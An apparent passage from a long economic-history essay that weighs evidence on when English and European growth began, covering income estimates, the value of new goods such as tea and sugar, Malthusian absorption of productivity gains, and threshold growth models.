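The eighteenth century is harder for Goldstone because the output estimates show income and population rising together. He replies that Broadberry and colleagues overestimate farm output. Their estimates show farm output per head rising by 5.5 percent between 1750 and 1800, while three other sets of estimates show falls of 25 to 35 percent. Much of the difference comes from livestock, and the farm accounts do not systematically record animal numbers. Broadberry and colleagues' figures imply that home production supplied 84 pounds of meat a year for every person in Britain in the 1800s. Goldstone finds this implausible, since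 people in China ate 81 pounds of beef and pork per person in 2018. The comparison omits chicken, which weakens it. He also cites studies showing that poorer Britons born late in the century were shorter, which would be odd if they had been eating better.

The evidence on heights and calories makes a strong case that the farm figures are too high. But correcting them matters less than one might expect, because farming was by then less than a third of the economy. If farm output per head is reduced by 25 percent, growth in British GDP per head between the 1750s and the 1800s drops from 0.39 percent a year to 0.20 percent. In his reply, *Dating the Great Divergence*, Broadberry (2020) points out that population was also growing by 0.77 percent a year. Modern growth is usually defined as income per head and population rising together, and even the corrected figures meet that definition. Goldstone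 also requires growth to be fast, and 0.20 percent a year is about the rate England had averaged since the thirteenth century.

Broadberry's main objection is that English income held steady after each burst of growth, so the next burst began from a higher level. In Italy and Spain, growth alternated with decline, and income ended up about where it had started. He therefore thinks the important change was that the English economy stopped shrinking, and he traces this to the mid-fourteenth century. Goldstone answers that many societies kept their gains for a century or more and then grew no further.

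Van Zanden and Bolt criticize Goldstone for comparing selected decades. The yearly figures are very noisy (Dutch income appears to jump by 24 percent from 1546 to 1547), so someone who picks peaks and troughs is likely to find a cycle. They instead fit a trend to all the years, and find that income in Holland grew by about 0.2 percent a year from 1348 to 1807, with similar rates in each part of the period. They claim that growth was just as persistent in England, but their results don't support this. The English trend is only 0.02 percent a year from 1353 to 1663, then 0.79 percent until 1707, and 0.32 percent until 1822.

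The start of English growth can thus be dated to about 1350 if the test is avoiding decline, to 1650 if it is a lasting rise in income per head, to 1700 if population must rise too, and to after 1800 if growth must also be fast. Nicholas Crafts and Terence Mills looked for breaks in the output series and found that growth rose above one percent a year only after 1822. Income grew slowly throughout the eighteenth century, and the dispute is over whether that slow growth was the first stage of the takeoff or another burst that would have faded.

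Goldstone's remaining argument is about income levels. He puts the ceiling for pre-industrial societies at roughly $1,800 a head in 1990 dollars, and finds that incomes per head in Britain and the Netherlands in 1750 were within 15 percent of the peak Italy reached around 1450. Even in 1800, British income per head was only 10 to 25 percent above that peak. He also estimates that income per head was higher in the richest part of China in 1020 than in Britain in 1750. He gets the Chinese figure by multiplying the national average by 1.75, a ratio that Broadberry and his co-authors had suggested for the richest region.

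These comparisons depend on how historians calculate early income levels. They fix each country's income relative to the others at a nineteenth-century date, then work backwards using its growth rates. Suppose Italian income was 100 in 1850. If the series shows no growth since 1450, it puts income in 1450 at 100 too, but if income actually grew by a quarter, it was only 80 in 1450. A method that understates growth therefore makes early incomes look too high. Broadberry uses the same reasoning against Goldstone's correction to British farming, because slower growth before 1800 would mean that Britain was already richer in 1700.

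Van Zanden and Bolt think that both the Italian and the Chinese peaks are too high for this reason. In the Chinese series, grain output determines about three quarters of the GDP estimate, and population is used as a proxy for textile production. For Italy, a separate comparison of Tuscany with England and Holland in 1427 provides a direct check, and it gives Tuscany a much smaller lead than the backward calculation implies. If the smaller lead is right, Britain passed the Italian peak earlier than Goldstone's figures suggest. It is less clear that the Chinese peak is too high, since another group of researchers found that wage-based and output-based estimates for 1738 to 1850 agreed fairly closely.

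## Why cheaper books, watches and new goods barely raise the averages

Any estimate of real income depends on a price index, so some of the stagnation measured before 1800 could come from how historians build that index. Hersh and Voth (2022), in *Sweet Diversity*, argue that European living standards may have risen substantially because of tea, coffee, sugar and other new goods, and that the usual real-wage series largely omit this gain.

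A price index gives little weight to a good on which people spend little, however fast the good improves. This is the correct way to measure living standards, and it explains why cheap books barely raised the averages. But an index can also leave out goods that did not exist at the start, or treat a better good as if it were the old one. Only these errors can make growth look slower than it was.

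### How spending shares work

The simplest price index tracks the cost of whatever people bought in the first year, so each good counts in proportion to its share of that year's spending. Suppose a good takes a share *s* of the budget and its price falls by a fraction *f* while all other prices stay the same. The old basket now costs 1 − *sf* times as much as before, so someone with the same money income can buy it and have *sf* of that income left over. Real income therefore rises by about *sf*, the good's spending share times its proportional price fall.

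Suppose a good accounts for 0.2 percent of spending and its price falls by 80 percent, roughly as the price of Dutch books did in the first decades of printing. The old basket then costs 0.16 percent less. This understates the gain, because people buy more of a good when it gets cheaper. If they keep spending 0.2 percent of their budget on it, we have to apply the rule to each small step of the price fall. The steps add up to 0.2 percent times the natural logarithm of 5, or about 0.3 percent. Over a century that is 0.003 percent a year, which is too small for historians to detect. If bread fell in price by the same proportion and stayed at 40 percent of spending, real income would rise by about 90 percent.

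Estimates of real wages also depend on which year's basket is used. Phelps Brown and Hopkins gave food a fixed weight of 70 percent in their wage series for all seven centuries. In 1980, D. Loschky reworked the series with baskets from later years, which give more weight to manufactured goods that had become cheaper. Hersh and Voth report that real wages in his version returned to their post-Black Death peak by the mid-eighteenth century, a hundred years earlier than in the original.

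### Books, nails and cotton

Clark applies the share rule to English goods before 1800. From craftsmen's wages relative to book prices, he estimates that productivity in bookmaking rose by 2.6 percent a year from the 1450s to the 1550s, by 0.8 percent a year for another century, and then not at all until the 1850s. But in the first decade of the sixteenth century England produced only about 20,000 volumes a year, worth 0.02 percent of national income. By the 1550s it produced 100,000 a year, but prices had fallen so far that these were still worth only 0.11 percent of national income. Even if books had made up 0.11 percent of income since the 1450s, a century of this productivity growth would have added less than 0.3 percent to English income.

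Dittmar (2011), in *Information Technology and Economic Change*, notes that economists have found no macroeconomic evidence of printing's impact, although cities with early presses grew faster than similar cities without them. Dittmar compares this with the computer, which had no visible effect on national productivity figures until the mid-1990s. Clark's shares largely explain why readers' direct gains don't show up in the averages. His price series misses some of those gains because it tracks a book of fixed characteristics. According to *Technological Change and the Market for Books, 1450-1550* (2025), printers also began offering more variety, including shorter and simpler books for poorer, less literate readers. Even if the true gain were ten times what Clark's figures imply, it would still be under 3 percent of income over a century.

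Books' small share limits only what people gained as buyers of books. If a manual taught a farmer a better crop rotation, the extra wheat would count as farm output, which had a very large weight in the averages. So books' small share can't explain why the knowledge in them did so little for farming or building before 1800.

Nails followed a similar path to books over a longer period. In the early thirteenth century a pound of nails cost 3.3 pence and a craftsman earned 2.4 pence a day, so a pound cost him more than a day's wages. By the late eighteenth century a craftsman's daily wage bought five pounds of nails. Productivity in nail making had risen nearly sevenfold, but nails were always a small part of the cost of a house. Clark finds that paper, glass, spectacles, clocks, paint, pepper, silk and gunpowder also became much cheaper relative to wages before 1800. Most of these were luxuries,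 and ordinary people spent most of their money on basic food, clothing and shelter.

Cotton cloth was different because people bought so much of it. The next table gives Clark's breakdown of productivity growth in England between the 1760s and the 1860s.

| Sector | Productivity growth (% a year) | Share of national income (%) | Contribution (percentage points a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton | 2.4 | 6 | 0.18 |
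| Woollens | 1.1 | 4 | 0.05 |
| Iron and steel | 1.4 | 1 | 0.02 |
| Coal mining | 0.2 | 2 | 0.00 |
| Transport | 1.2 | 8 | 0.09 |
| Agriculture | 0.3 | 30 | 0.07 |
| Whole economy | 0.40 | 100 | 0.40 |

Turning a pound of raw cotton into cloth took about 18 hours of work in the 1760s and an hour and a half in the 1860s. Productivity grew no faster in cotton than it had in books three centuries earlier, but cotton was more than fifty times as large a part of the economy. All textiles together contributed 0.24 of the 0.40 percentage points of annual productivity growth, so productivity in the other 89 percent of the economy grew by less than 0.2 percent a year. Cotton's contribution may be somewhat smaller than the 0.18 points Clark shows, because his rounded figures multiply to 0.14.

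An economy can grow faster without any industry improving faster than before, if the fast-improving industries become a larger share of it. If cotton had remained at, say, half a percent of national income, its improvement of 2.4 percent a year would have added only about 0.01 percentage points to national growth.

The economic historians Nicholas Crafts and C. K. Harley estimated in 1992 that output per worker in British industry grew by only 0.26 percent a year from 1759 to 1801 and 0.21 percent from 1801 to 1831. Kelly and Ó Gráda (2015), in *Adam Smith, Watch Prices, and the Industrial Revolution*, cite these figures along with Deirdre McCloskey's estimate that productivity in cotton grew by 2.6 percent a year between 1780 and 1860. The two measures differ slightly, but a tenfold gap suggests that much of British industry was hardly improving. Broadberry and colleagues put growth in output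 per industrial worker at 0.63 and 0.68 percent a year for the same periods. Neither pair of estimates shows much acceleration, so by 1831 cotton was apparently too small to raise even the industrial average by much.

### Putting a value on tea and sugar

In 1550 nobody could buy tea in an English market at any price. An index that includes tea only once people drink it leaves out whatever they gained from its arrival. To estimate that gain, economists work out the lowest price at which nobody would buy any, and treat the good as if its price had fallen from that level.

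Hersh and Voth estimate buyers' gain from a good with the economist Jerry Hausman's formula, which assumes that demand follows a straight line. If a one percent price rise cuts purchases by *e* percent, the price would have to rise by 1/*e* of its present level for purchases to reach zero. The buyers' gain is the area of a triangle with that price rise as its height and the quantity bought as its base. As a fraction of income, it equals the good's spending share divided by 2*e*, so the gain is larger when buyers respond less to price. Sugar took about 4.4 percent of English spending around 1800. Hersh and Voth's simplest estimate of *e* for sugar is 0.4, which gives a gain of 5.5 percent of income.

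Hersh and Voth estimated *e* from yearly changes in prices and imports, and also tried a version that relied on naval wars disrupting shipping. By this method, they put the combined gain from sugar, tea and coffee at roughly 10 to 14 percent of income. The wartime version implausibly implies that people bought more sugar when its price rose, so Hersh and Voth replaced the result for sugar with the average for tea and coffee. This makes the total gain 7.7 to 9.6 percent.

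Their second method, which Greenwood and Kopecky developed to value personal computers, fits a model of demand to the whole history of a good. Between 1600 and 1800, the real price of sugar fell from over 32 pence a pound to about 8, and yearly consumption rose from almost nothing to 23 pounds a head. The price of tea fell by 91 percent after 1690. The method gives a total gain of 7 to 9 percent, although the model fits the sugar data poorly. Hersh and Voth think this estimate may be too low, because the model assumes constant tastes and people may have needed time to acquire a taste for tea.

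Some earlier estimates of how little sugar buyers responded to price would put the gain from sugar alone at 22 to 32 percent, which seems to us too high. With *e* at 0.4, the formula implies that people would stop buying sugar at about 29 pence a pound. This fits the very low consumption of 1600, when sugar cost a little more than that. For the gain to reach 22 percent, people would have to keep buying sugar until the price reached about 90 pence. A total gain of around 10 percent is more believable. For the total to fall below 3 percent, *e* would have to be over 1.4, far above any estimate Hersh and Voth consider.

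We can't add the full 10 percent to every real-wage series. Clark's index uses spending shares from the 1790s, so it already includes part of the benefit from cheaper sugar and tea. The estimates also cover only the gains to English consumers. Sugar became cheaper partly because planters in the Caribbean exploited more slave labour, and an English price index does not include the harm to the people they enslaved.

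### Better watches and cheaper light

Changing quality is a separate problem, and watches are a good example because they improved so much. Adam Smith claimed in 1776 that a watch movement that cost twenty pounds in the mid-1600s might by then cost twenty shillings, a fall of 95 percent. To test this, Kelly and Ó Gráda collected the values owners gave for more than 3,200 stolen watches in trials at the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, between 1685 and 1810.

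The real price of silver watches fell by 1.3 percent a year from 1710 to 1809, or about 75 percent over a century, and gold watches fell at the same rate. These figures compare watches at the same price rank in each period, but the average watch was probably getting better. Kelly and Ó Gráda therefore made a second estimate, in which they assumed that a silver watch more expensive than three quarters of those stolen in the 1710s was only as good as the median watch of the 1770s. This gives a fall of 2 percent a year, or 87 percent over a century, which is not far short of Smith's claim. They have no direct measure of quality, so the size of this adjustment is a guess.

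Even so, watches could hardly affect the averages. In the 1790s the median stolen silver watch was worth £2, about two weeks' pay for a London building labourer. If he bought one every twenty years, he spent roughly 0.2 percent of his earnings on watches. A price fall of 1.3 percent a year then raised his real income by less than 0.003 percent a year. Raising the fall to 2 percent adds only about another 0.001 percentage points, so an error in measuring quality matters little when people spend so little on the good.

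Another way to account for quality is to price what a good does for its owner. William Nordhaus did this for light in a chapter of *The Economics of New Goods* (Bresnahan and Gordon, 1996). He calculated the price of a fixed amount of light for an hour, so a lamp giving twice as much light for the same money would count as half the price. He concluded that cost-of-living indexes have greatly understated how far prices have fallen. Fouquet (2017) puts the discrepancy for lighting at between 25-fold and 750-fold, depending on the method. The economist Charles Hulten disputed Nordhaus's result, which covers roughly the last two centuries. If Nordhaus is right, incomes have grown faster since 1800 than the figures show, which sharpens the contrast with earlier centuries.

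Quality can also get worse. *The Consumer Revolution Measured* (Spliet and McCants, 2026) uses inventories of Amsterdam households to compare the prices of new and second-hand goods. Over the eighteenth century, second-hand values fell persistently while new goods became more expensive, because people were buying goods that wore out sooner. Fragile ceramics competed with precious-metal tableware, and cotton and mixed cloth lasted less well than linen and wool. An index that treated a cotton shirt as equal to a linen one would overstate the buyer's gain.

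### How much stagnation remains, and for whom

A gain of 10 percent between 1600 and 1800 is about 0.05 percent a year. Adding it to the output estimates for England would raise growth in income per head from about 0.34 percent a year to 0.38 percent. Hersh and Voth suggest their figure may be a lower bound, since it leaves out potatoes, tomatoes, chocolate, spices and tobacco. But even if new goods and better quality had together raised living standards by 30 percent, that would be 0.13 percent a year, less than a tenth of the modern rate. Corrections of this size could turn the flat real wages that Clark finds into slow growth, but growth would still be far slower than it later became.

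The figures after 1800 need correcting too. Hersh and Voth cite an estimate that a growing variety of goods added 2.2 to 2.6 percent to American real income between 1970 and 2000. That is about 0.08 percent a year, more than the yearly gain from tea, sugar and coffee. Fouquet finds that the value consumers got from heating, transport and lighting beyond what they paid rose as a share of GDP from the early nineteenth century until the second half of the twentieth. Collis, Diewert and colleagues (2025), in *GDP-B*, point out that GDP still measures new and free goods poorly. Correcting the figures both before and after 1800 might leave the takeoff as sharp as it looks now.

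The rich gained much more than the averages suggest. Clark calculated a hypothetical real wage for English people with the tastes of modern consumers, who spend more on books, furnishings and varied food. By the mid-seventeenth century it was nearly two and a half times its level of 1280–1349, while the real wage of farm workers had risen by only a third. He had no wage records for professionals such as priests, doctors and lawyers, so he assumed their pay moved in line with farm wages. The comparison probably exaggerates the gain, because modern tastes developed partly in response to which goods became cheap. Still, people who could afford glass windows, painted walls and books would have seen great progress well before 1800, while labourers living mostly on bread would have seen little.

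In Amsterdam, Spliet and McCants found that the cost of furnishing a respectable home and dressing its occupants fell by 30 percent for middling households in the seventeenth century. A household that spent a fifth of its income on these things, for example, would have saved about 6 percent of its income. Labouring families also acquired the new goods at first, but they lost possessions when their real wages began to fall in the eighteenth century, while middling households kept theirs. Because the newer goods had little resale value, poor families also found it harder to raise money at the pawnshop.

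English labourers shared in some of the gains. By 1800 working-class households spent nearly a tenth of their budgets on sugar, tea and coffee. Workers, servants, artisans and lodgers made up only 16 of the 202 watch-theft victims of known status between 1700 and 1730, but 61 of 137 between 1780 and 1783. *The Consumer Revolution* defends Clark's view that the English were no richer in 1800 than in 1400. It argues that historians have misread probate inventories, the lists of goods that people left at death, and that the boom in consumption they see between 1600 and 1750 never took place. That may weaken the evidence on household possessions, but the quantities of tea and sugar come from import records.

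Hersh and Voth add that tea and sugar neither lowered death rates nor raised birth rates, so population growth did not cancel the benefit. Larger grain harvests might well have done both.

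## How population growth absorbed gains, and when productivity began to rise

Population growth can keep wages flat while people learn to produce more, as happened in England after 1600. Productivity rose by about half over the next two centuries, but the population roughly doubled, which was enough to cancel the gain for a day labourer. The most careful estimates show no rise in English productivity before 1600. If they are right, population growth had little or no gain to absorb in the first century and a half after Gutenberg.

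### From better techniques to more people

Suppose an economy makes everything with land and labour. Its output is

Y = A × Z^α × L^(1−α)

where Z is land, L is labour and A is productivity. The exponent α lies between 0 and 1, and it is larger the more output depends on land. Employers who compete for workers will pay each one what an extra worker adds to output, which is (1 − α) × A × (Z/L)^α. If the amount of land never changes and the labour force is a constant share of the population, taking logarithms gives

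log wage = constant + log productivity − α × log population

A 1 percent rise in productivity therefore raises the wage by 1 percent. A 1 percent rise in population lowers it by about α percent, because each worker has less land.

In a Malthusian economy, population also responds to wages. Suppose a better plough raises productivity by 10 percent, and α is 0.7. Wages rise by 10 percent at first, and the population starts to grow. Once there are about 15 percent more people, wages are back where they began and the growth stops, so the only lasting effect of the better plough is a larger population.

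In round figures used here for illustration, Europe's population grew from 70 million in 1450 to 180 million in 1800. If α was 0.70, as Bouscasse and colleagues estimated for England, wages in 1800 could equal those of 1450 only if productivity had risen by about 94 percent. That is growth of 0.19 percent a year, none of which would be visible in wages alone.

The required rise was probably smaller than the 94 percent given by the simple equation. A growing population also builds more barns, ploughs and workshops, and allowing for this lowers the figure to about 67 percent. Also, in 1450, a century after the Black Death, labour was scarce and wages were unusually high. If wages in 1800 were a quarter below those of 1450, for example, the simple equation gives a required rise of 45 percent.

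### Denser countries, not richer ones

If population growth absorbed the gains from better techniques, societies with better techniques should have ended up more crowded but no richer. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, tested this prediction on countries in the years 1, 1000 and 1500. In their model, parents spend a fixed share of their income on children, so the population stops growing only when each adult can afford exactly one surviving child. The income at which this happens depends on the cost of a child and the share parents spend, but not on technology.

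Ashraf and Galor measured technology mainly by how long ago the people of each region took up farming, since early farmers had a head start in writing, transport and metalworking. Across 147 countries, a 1 percent longer farming history was associated with a 1.09 percent higher population density in 1500, and 1 percent more productive land with a 0.58 percent higher density. These estimates compare countries on the same continent and adjust for latitude and access to water. Because some hidden factor might have caused both early farming and dense population, they also used the number of wild plant and animal species that people could domesticate in each region to predict when farming began there. This method, applied to the 96 countries with the necessary data, gave an even larger estimated effect of a longer farming history.

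Ashraf and Galor found no statistically significant effect of technology or good land on income per person. A small sample can easily miss a real effect, but the estimated effects on income were also only about a tenth as large as those on population density. The income figures, which come from Maddison, are the weak point. They cover fewer countries and would be worthless for this test if he had filled gaps by assuming that early incomes were flat. Maddison denied doing this, and Ashraf and Galor got similar results when they adjusted their method to guard against it.

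The time scale limits what we can infer from their results about Europe after 1450. By 1500 the average country in the sample had been farming for nearly 4,400 years, so its population had had thousands of years to grow in response to any improvement. Even if population growth absorbed gains over millennia, it might not have kept pace with progress in the 350 years after 1450.

### Measuring productivity from wages and population

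Bouscasse and colleagues used the wage equation to estimate English productivity from 1250 to 1870. Historians have long series for English wages and population, so if α is known, the equation gives productivity as the residual. They used Clark's wage series for unskilled building workers, averaged by decade.

To estimate α, they needed a change in population that neither wages nor techniques had caused, so they used the Black Death of 1348. They divided the change in wages between the 1340s and the 1360s by the change in population, and got a slope of 0.70. They skipped the 1350s because a statute of 1351 tried to hold wages at pre-plague levels. By their estimate, the Black Death killed 32 percent of the population, which at this slope raises wages by about 31 percent.

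Bouscasse and colleagues then built a fuller model, in which capital accumulates and population responds to income. In this model, before 1760, a 1 percent increase in land raises output by 0.54 percent, and the same increase in capital raises it by 0.23 percent. Because people add capital as their numbers grow, the effect of population on wages is 0.54 divided by 0.77, or 0.70 again. They held this slope to the Black Death estimate. When they instead estimated the slope from all six centuries of data, the productivity estimates hardly changed.

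The main evidence that productivity did not grow before 1600 is the path of population and real wages. From 1300 to 1450 the population of England fell by half, and real wages rose. From 1450 to 1600 the population recovered, and wages fell. By the 1630s both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300. The equation gives the same productivity at both dates whatever the value of α, so this result doesn't depend on the Black Death estimate. During the seventeenth century, England began to combine a larger population with higher wages than the old relationship allowed.

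The table shows average productivity growth in percent per decade for three versions of the model.

| Version | Before 1600 | 1600 to about 1800 | From 1810 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and labour only | 0 | 4 | 19 |
| Capital added | 0 | 3 | 16 |
| Capital added, and land becomes less important after 1760 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Bouscasse and colleagues prefer an estimate in which English productivity did not grow from 1250 to 1590, then grew 2 percent a decade from 1600 to 1800 and 5 percent a decade from 1810 to 1860. Productivity was 95 percent higher in 1850 than in 1500.

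The estimate of zero growth is more secure than the other two rates. It appears in all three versions, and in the preferred one its 95 percent range is only −1 to 1 percent a decade. In that version the ranges for the later periods, 1 to 4 percent and 3 to 8 percent, overlap, and the estimates have changed between drafts. In 2023 Bouscasse and colleagues reported 3 percent a decade up to 1760 and 6 percent afterwards, while an essay by Steinsson, a co-author, gives 3 and 4 percent.

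The date of 1600 is also uncertain. In the simplest version of the model, the probability that growth began before 1640 is 59 percent, rising to 73 percent for a start before 1680. The fuller versions favour 1600 more strongly. Bouscasse and colleagues name printing, the spread of literacy, the Reformation and the growth of foreign trade among the developments that came at about the right time. The dates alone aren't enough to tell which of these raised productivity, but they do show that it began to rise well before 1750, when the number of English technical titles started growing faster.

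Broadberry's output estimates provide a check, since they rest largely on different records. They show the population growing by 0.51 percent a year in the first half of the seventeenth century. If productivity was growing by 2 percent a decade, the fuller model predicts that wages fell by about 0.1 percent a year, and Broadberry's series shows income per head falling at that rate. In the second half of the century, when the population stopped growing, the model predicts that wages rose by about 0.3 percent a year, while his series shows income per head rising by 0.82 percent. People were working more days by then, and wages and income per head need not move together, but steady productivity growth of 2 percent a decade clearly does not fully explain the rise in income.

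### When land began to matter less

The English economy grew much faster after 1760, and Bouscasse and colleagues attribute a large part of the acceleration to land becoming less important. Before coal and steam, most energy came from people, draught animals and firewood, which all needed land for food, fodder or trees, whereas a steam engine needed only coal. In the wage equation, this change is a fall in α, which means that population growth lowers wages less.

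The fall in land's weight in output is estimated from data on rents and capital, which are available from 1760. The numbers of workers and machines then rose sharply while the supply of land stayed the same. If land had remained as important, rents would have risen sharply too, but they rose only modestly. The estimated weight of land therefore drops from 0.54 before 1760 to 0.29 in 1860. A doubling of the population cuts wages by 38 percent with the old weights, but by only 27 percent with those of 1860.

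England's population grew from 6 million in 1740 to almost 20 million in 1860, yet real wages rose after 1800. If land had remained as important to production as before, only very rapid productivity growth could have produced this result. Estimated productivity growth is 16 percent a decade in the model that holds land's importance constant, compared with 5 percent in the preferred version, which allows it to change.

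Technology may have contributed more than the lower figure suggests. Bouscasse and colleagues acknowledge that the shift to coal can be classed as a rise in productivity or as a change in the structure of the economy, depending on how detailed the model is. The steam engine was a product of useful knowledge, so an estimate of what knowledge did for the British economy after 1800 should include at least part of what they attribute to land.

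Their model could also explain why wages were flat in the early Industrial Revolution. Between 1730 and 1800 English real wages fell slightly, although productivity was growing. Friedrich Engels blamed capitalists for taking the gains. Bouscasse and colleagues think fast population growth was enough to hold wages down. The economic historian Robert Allen, using different data and methods, also found that wages would not have stagnated without fast population growth.

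### How fast population could absorb a gain

Malthus's mechanism can keep progress from raising incomes only if population grows quickly in response to higher wages, and in England the response was slow. Bouscasse and colleagues found that a doubling of real income raised population growth by only about 3 to 6 percentage points a decade. The lower figure is based on the assumption that people worked the same number of days every year, and it is too imprecise to rule out no response. The higher figure is based on Humphries and Weisdorf's estimates of how the number of days worked changed, and it is clearly above zero.

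One measure of this speed is the half-life of a shock, meaning the time the population takes to recover half its losses from a plague. The estimate is 356 years if days of work are assumed constant and 115 years if they are allowed to change. Earlier studies of England by other economists gave 107 and 431 years, so the estimates vary widely, but none is shorter than about a century.

We can use these half-lives to calculate how much progress population growth would have hidden. We assume that better techniques and the capital that goes with them would raise wages at a steady rate if population stayed constant. The table shows wages, as a multiple of their starting level, when population responds.

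| Growth with constant population | Time | Wage with no response | Half-life of 356 years | Half-life of 115 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a decade | 100 years | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 2% a decade | 350 years | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 1.5% a year | 100 years | 4.4 | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| 1.5% a year | 350 years | 183 | 45 | 9 |

Population growth could have absorbed most of the gains from slow technical progress. With the faster population response, techniques that would otherwise have doubled wages between 1450 and 1800 would have raised them by only about a third, and errors in the early data could easily hide a rise of that size. But at the modern rate of progress, wages would have tripled within a century even with the faster response. European techniques before 1800 therefore cannot have been improving at anything like the modern pace.

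Population also grew for reasons other than wages. In the model, plague and other causes repeatedly reduced England's population from the early fourteenth century until about 1500, and much of the later recovery happened because these losses ended. Population growth lowers wages whatever its cause, so the table may understate how much it hid gains in particular centuries.

For England after 1600, we can avoid this problem by using the population growth that actually occurred. Productivity growth of 2 percent a decade adds up to about 49 percent between 1600 and 1800. Broadberry's growth rates imply that the population a little more than doubled, which is enough to cancel a productivity gain of around 50 percent. If the population had not grown, wages would have been about two thirds higher in 1800, but over two centuries that is only 0.26 percent a year, about a sixth of the modern rate.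 Absorption can explain why English labourers gained so little in this period, but not why the takeoff did not come sooner, because productivity was growing too slowly to produce one even without population growth.

A weak response also means that wages in a Malthusian economy need not stay near subsistence. If productivity keeps growing, wages settle at the level where population growth offsets the gains, and faster productivity growth raises that level. With land as important as it was before 1760, productivity growth of 3 percent a decade would eventually double wages, and 6 percent would quadruple them. Golden ages such as Holland's are therefore compatible with the model. Once productivity stopped growing, wages would take centuries to drift back down.

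Population growth may even improve techniques. *From Malthusian Disequilibrium to the Post-Malthusian Era*, a study of Germany from 1730 to 1870, suggests that in the half-century before unification in 1871 technology improved as population grew, and that this improvement kept wages from falling. A larger population provides a larger market, in which people can specialize, and may help farming methods spread. Where this happens, the wage equation still holds, but productivity and population no longer move independently.

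### Objections to the English estimates

Bouscasse and colleagues treat wages as a measure of what an extra worker added to output. In medieval England, however, lords could force many people to work, and employers with little competition could underpay the rest. Underpayment by a constant proportion would not affect the estimates of productivity growth, but if the labour market slowly became freer, wages would rise for that reason alone, and the estimates would wrongly include the rise as productivity growth. Bouscasse and colleagues chose building workers partly because their work was relatively voluntary, and they think any such change was too slow to matter much. They got similar results using the wages of farm workers and craftsmen.

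Changes in the number of days worked are a more serious difficulty. With a slope of 0.70, halving the population should raise day wages by 62 percent, but real day wages rose by 161 percent between 1270 and 1440. Humphries and Weisdorf's figures imply that people worked about a third fewer days by 1440, which would make labour scarcer still and explain much of the difference. If we accept those figures, estimated productivity growth rises from 2 to 3 percent a decade after 1600 and from 5 to 6 percent after 1810, but the starting date stays the same. Historians still disagree about how much the number of days worked changed.

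The finding of no growth before 1600 also depends on how many people lived in England in 1300. Village and manor records show how the population changed before 1540, but not its absolute level. Bouscasse and colleagues estimated the level within their model, assuming that the peak before the plague was probably between 4.5 and 6 million. At a slope of 0.70, moving from one end of this range to the other changes estimated productivity in 1300 by about 22 percent. If the true population was near the bottom of the range and they put it near the top, productivity could have grown by up to 0.06 percent a year between 1300 and 1630, which would still be very slow. Their results barely changed when they used the lower population estimates of Broadberry and colleagues.

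The assumption that land is fixed is also a problem because the English drained marshes, cleared woods and enclosed common fields. The fuller model counts spending on such improvements as capital, but it has no direct data on capital before 1760. It counts the effects of changes in who owned or controlled the land, such as Henry VIII's seizure of monastic estates, as productivity. It does the same with foreign trade, although importing food in effect uses land abroad.

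Coal is the most awkward case for the model's assumption that the importance of land, α, stayed constant until 1760, which is when data on rents and capital begin. According to figures from the historian E. A. Wrigley that Bouscasse and colleagues reproduce, coal already supplied half of the energy used in England and Wales in 1700, up from about a tenth in 1560. If coal was relieving the pressure on land throughout the seventeenth century, some of the productivity growth they find after 1600 may be a fall in α. The evidence that the old relationship between wages and population broke down in that century would stand, but the breakdown would owe more to fuel and less to better methods in general.

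Clark's productivity series contradicts theirs. All income goes to someone as wages, rent or a return on capital, so if techniques improve, at least one of these payments must rise in real terms. Clark therefore uses a weighted average of them to track productivity. By this measure, English productivity was no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth, and it swung widely in between. Clark commented that the swings are very hard to explain unless they are measurement errors.

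Bouscasse and colleagues found several reasons for the disagreement. A mistake in Clark's 2010 series, which he corrected in 2016, made productivity appear to drop by more than a fifth between the 1540s and the 1550s. His early rent estimates are also uncertain. Between 1250 and 1500, rents fall by 32 percent in the 2010 version but rise by 45 percent in the 2016 version. To weight the three kinds of income, he assumed that 34 percent of the population worked, for 300 days a year, throughout the period. Some of the remaining gap comes from choices about how to average these weights.

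Neither side has good evidence on early rents, and Bouscasse and colleagues infer those before 1760 from their model. But their estimates rely mainly on wages and population, which historians know better, and match other evidence more closely. Allen estimates that productivity in English farming was 162 percent higher in 1850 than in 1500, which is hard to reconcile with no gain in the economy as a whole. If Clark's series were right, the gap between knowledge and income would be even harder to explain, because four centuries of printing, science and invention would not have raised English productivity.

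## Growth models with a long build-up and a late switch

Population growth hid some of the gains from better techniques before 1800, but it can't explain why techniques improved slowly for so long and then much faster. Historians usually look for an event that changed the pace, such as cheap coal or a change of government, but some economists think none is needed. In their models, known as unified growth theory, the same equations produce both the centuries of stagnation and the later growth.

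The models produce a late switch in two ways. In some, knowledge builds up without visible effect until it passes a threshold and a new way of producing becomes profitable. In others, growth accelerates because each gain makes the next one come a little sooner. Either process can look like stagnation for a very long time.

### Factories that do not pay yet

Hansen and Prescott (1998), in *Malthus to Solow*, give the simplest threshold model. People can make the economy's one good on family farms, which need land, or in factories, which do not. With K for capital, L for labour and Z for land, the two technologies are

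farm output = A_farm × K^0.1 × L^0.6 × Z^0.3

factory output = A_factory × K^0.4 × L^0.6

Productivity rises steadily in both, for reasons outside the model. At first everyone works on farms. Better farming raises the population, which grows just fast enough to keep wages constant.

A factory opens when it can make a unit of the good for less than the good is worth. If the wage is w and hiring a unit of capital costs r, the lowest possible cost per unit is

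(r / 0.4)^0.4 × (w / 0.6)^0.6 / A_factory

Hansen and Prescott count time in generations of 35 years and assume that factory productivity grows by 51.8 percent per generation, or about 1.2 percent a year. If a worker earns 1 unit of output per generation and renting capital costs 2.4 units, a unit of factory output costs 2.78 divided by A_factory, the level of factory productivity. The capital rent covers wear, plus interest of about 2.5 percent a year. The table starts A_factory at 1 and keeps wages at the farm level.

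| Generation | Factory productivity | Cost of making one unit | Does a factory pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.78 | No |
| 1 | 1.52 | 1.83 | No |
| 2 | 2.30 | 1.21 | No |
| 3 | 3.50 | 0.80 | Yes |

In Hansen and Prescott's simulation, factory productivity more than doubles in the first two generations without affecting anyone's income. Once factories become profitable, they draw workers off the land and wages rise. Land limits output less and less, so population growth no longer cancels the gains. After three generations, less than 1 percent of labour and capital is left on farms. Land also loses value relative to output, as it did in the United States, where farmland was worth 88 percent of a year's GDP in 1870 and 9 percent in 1990.

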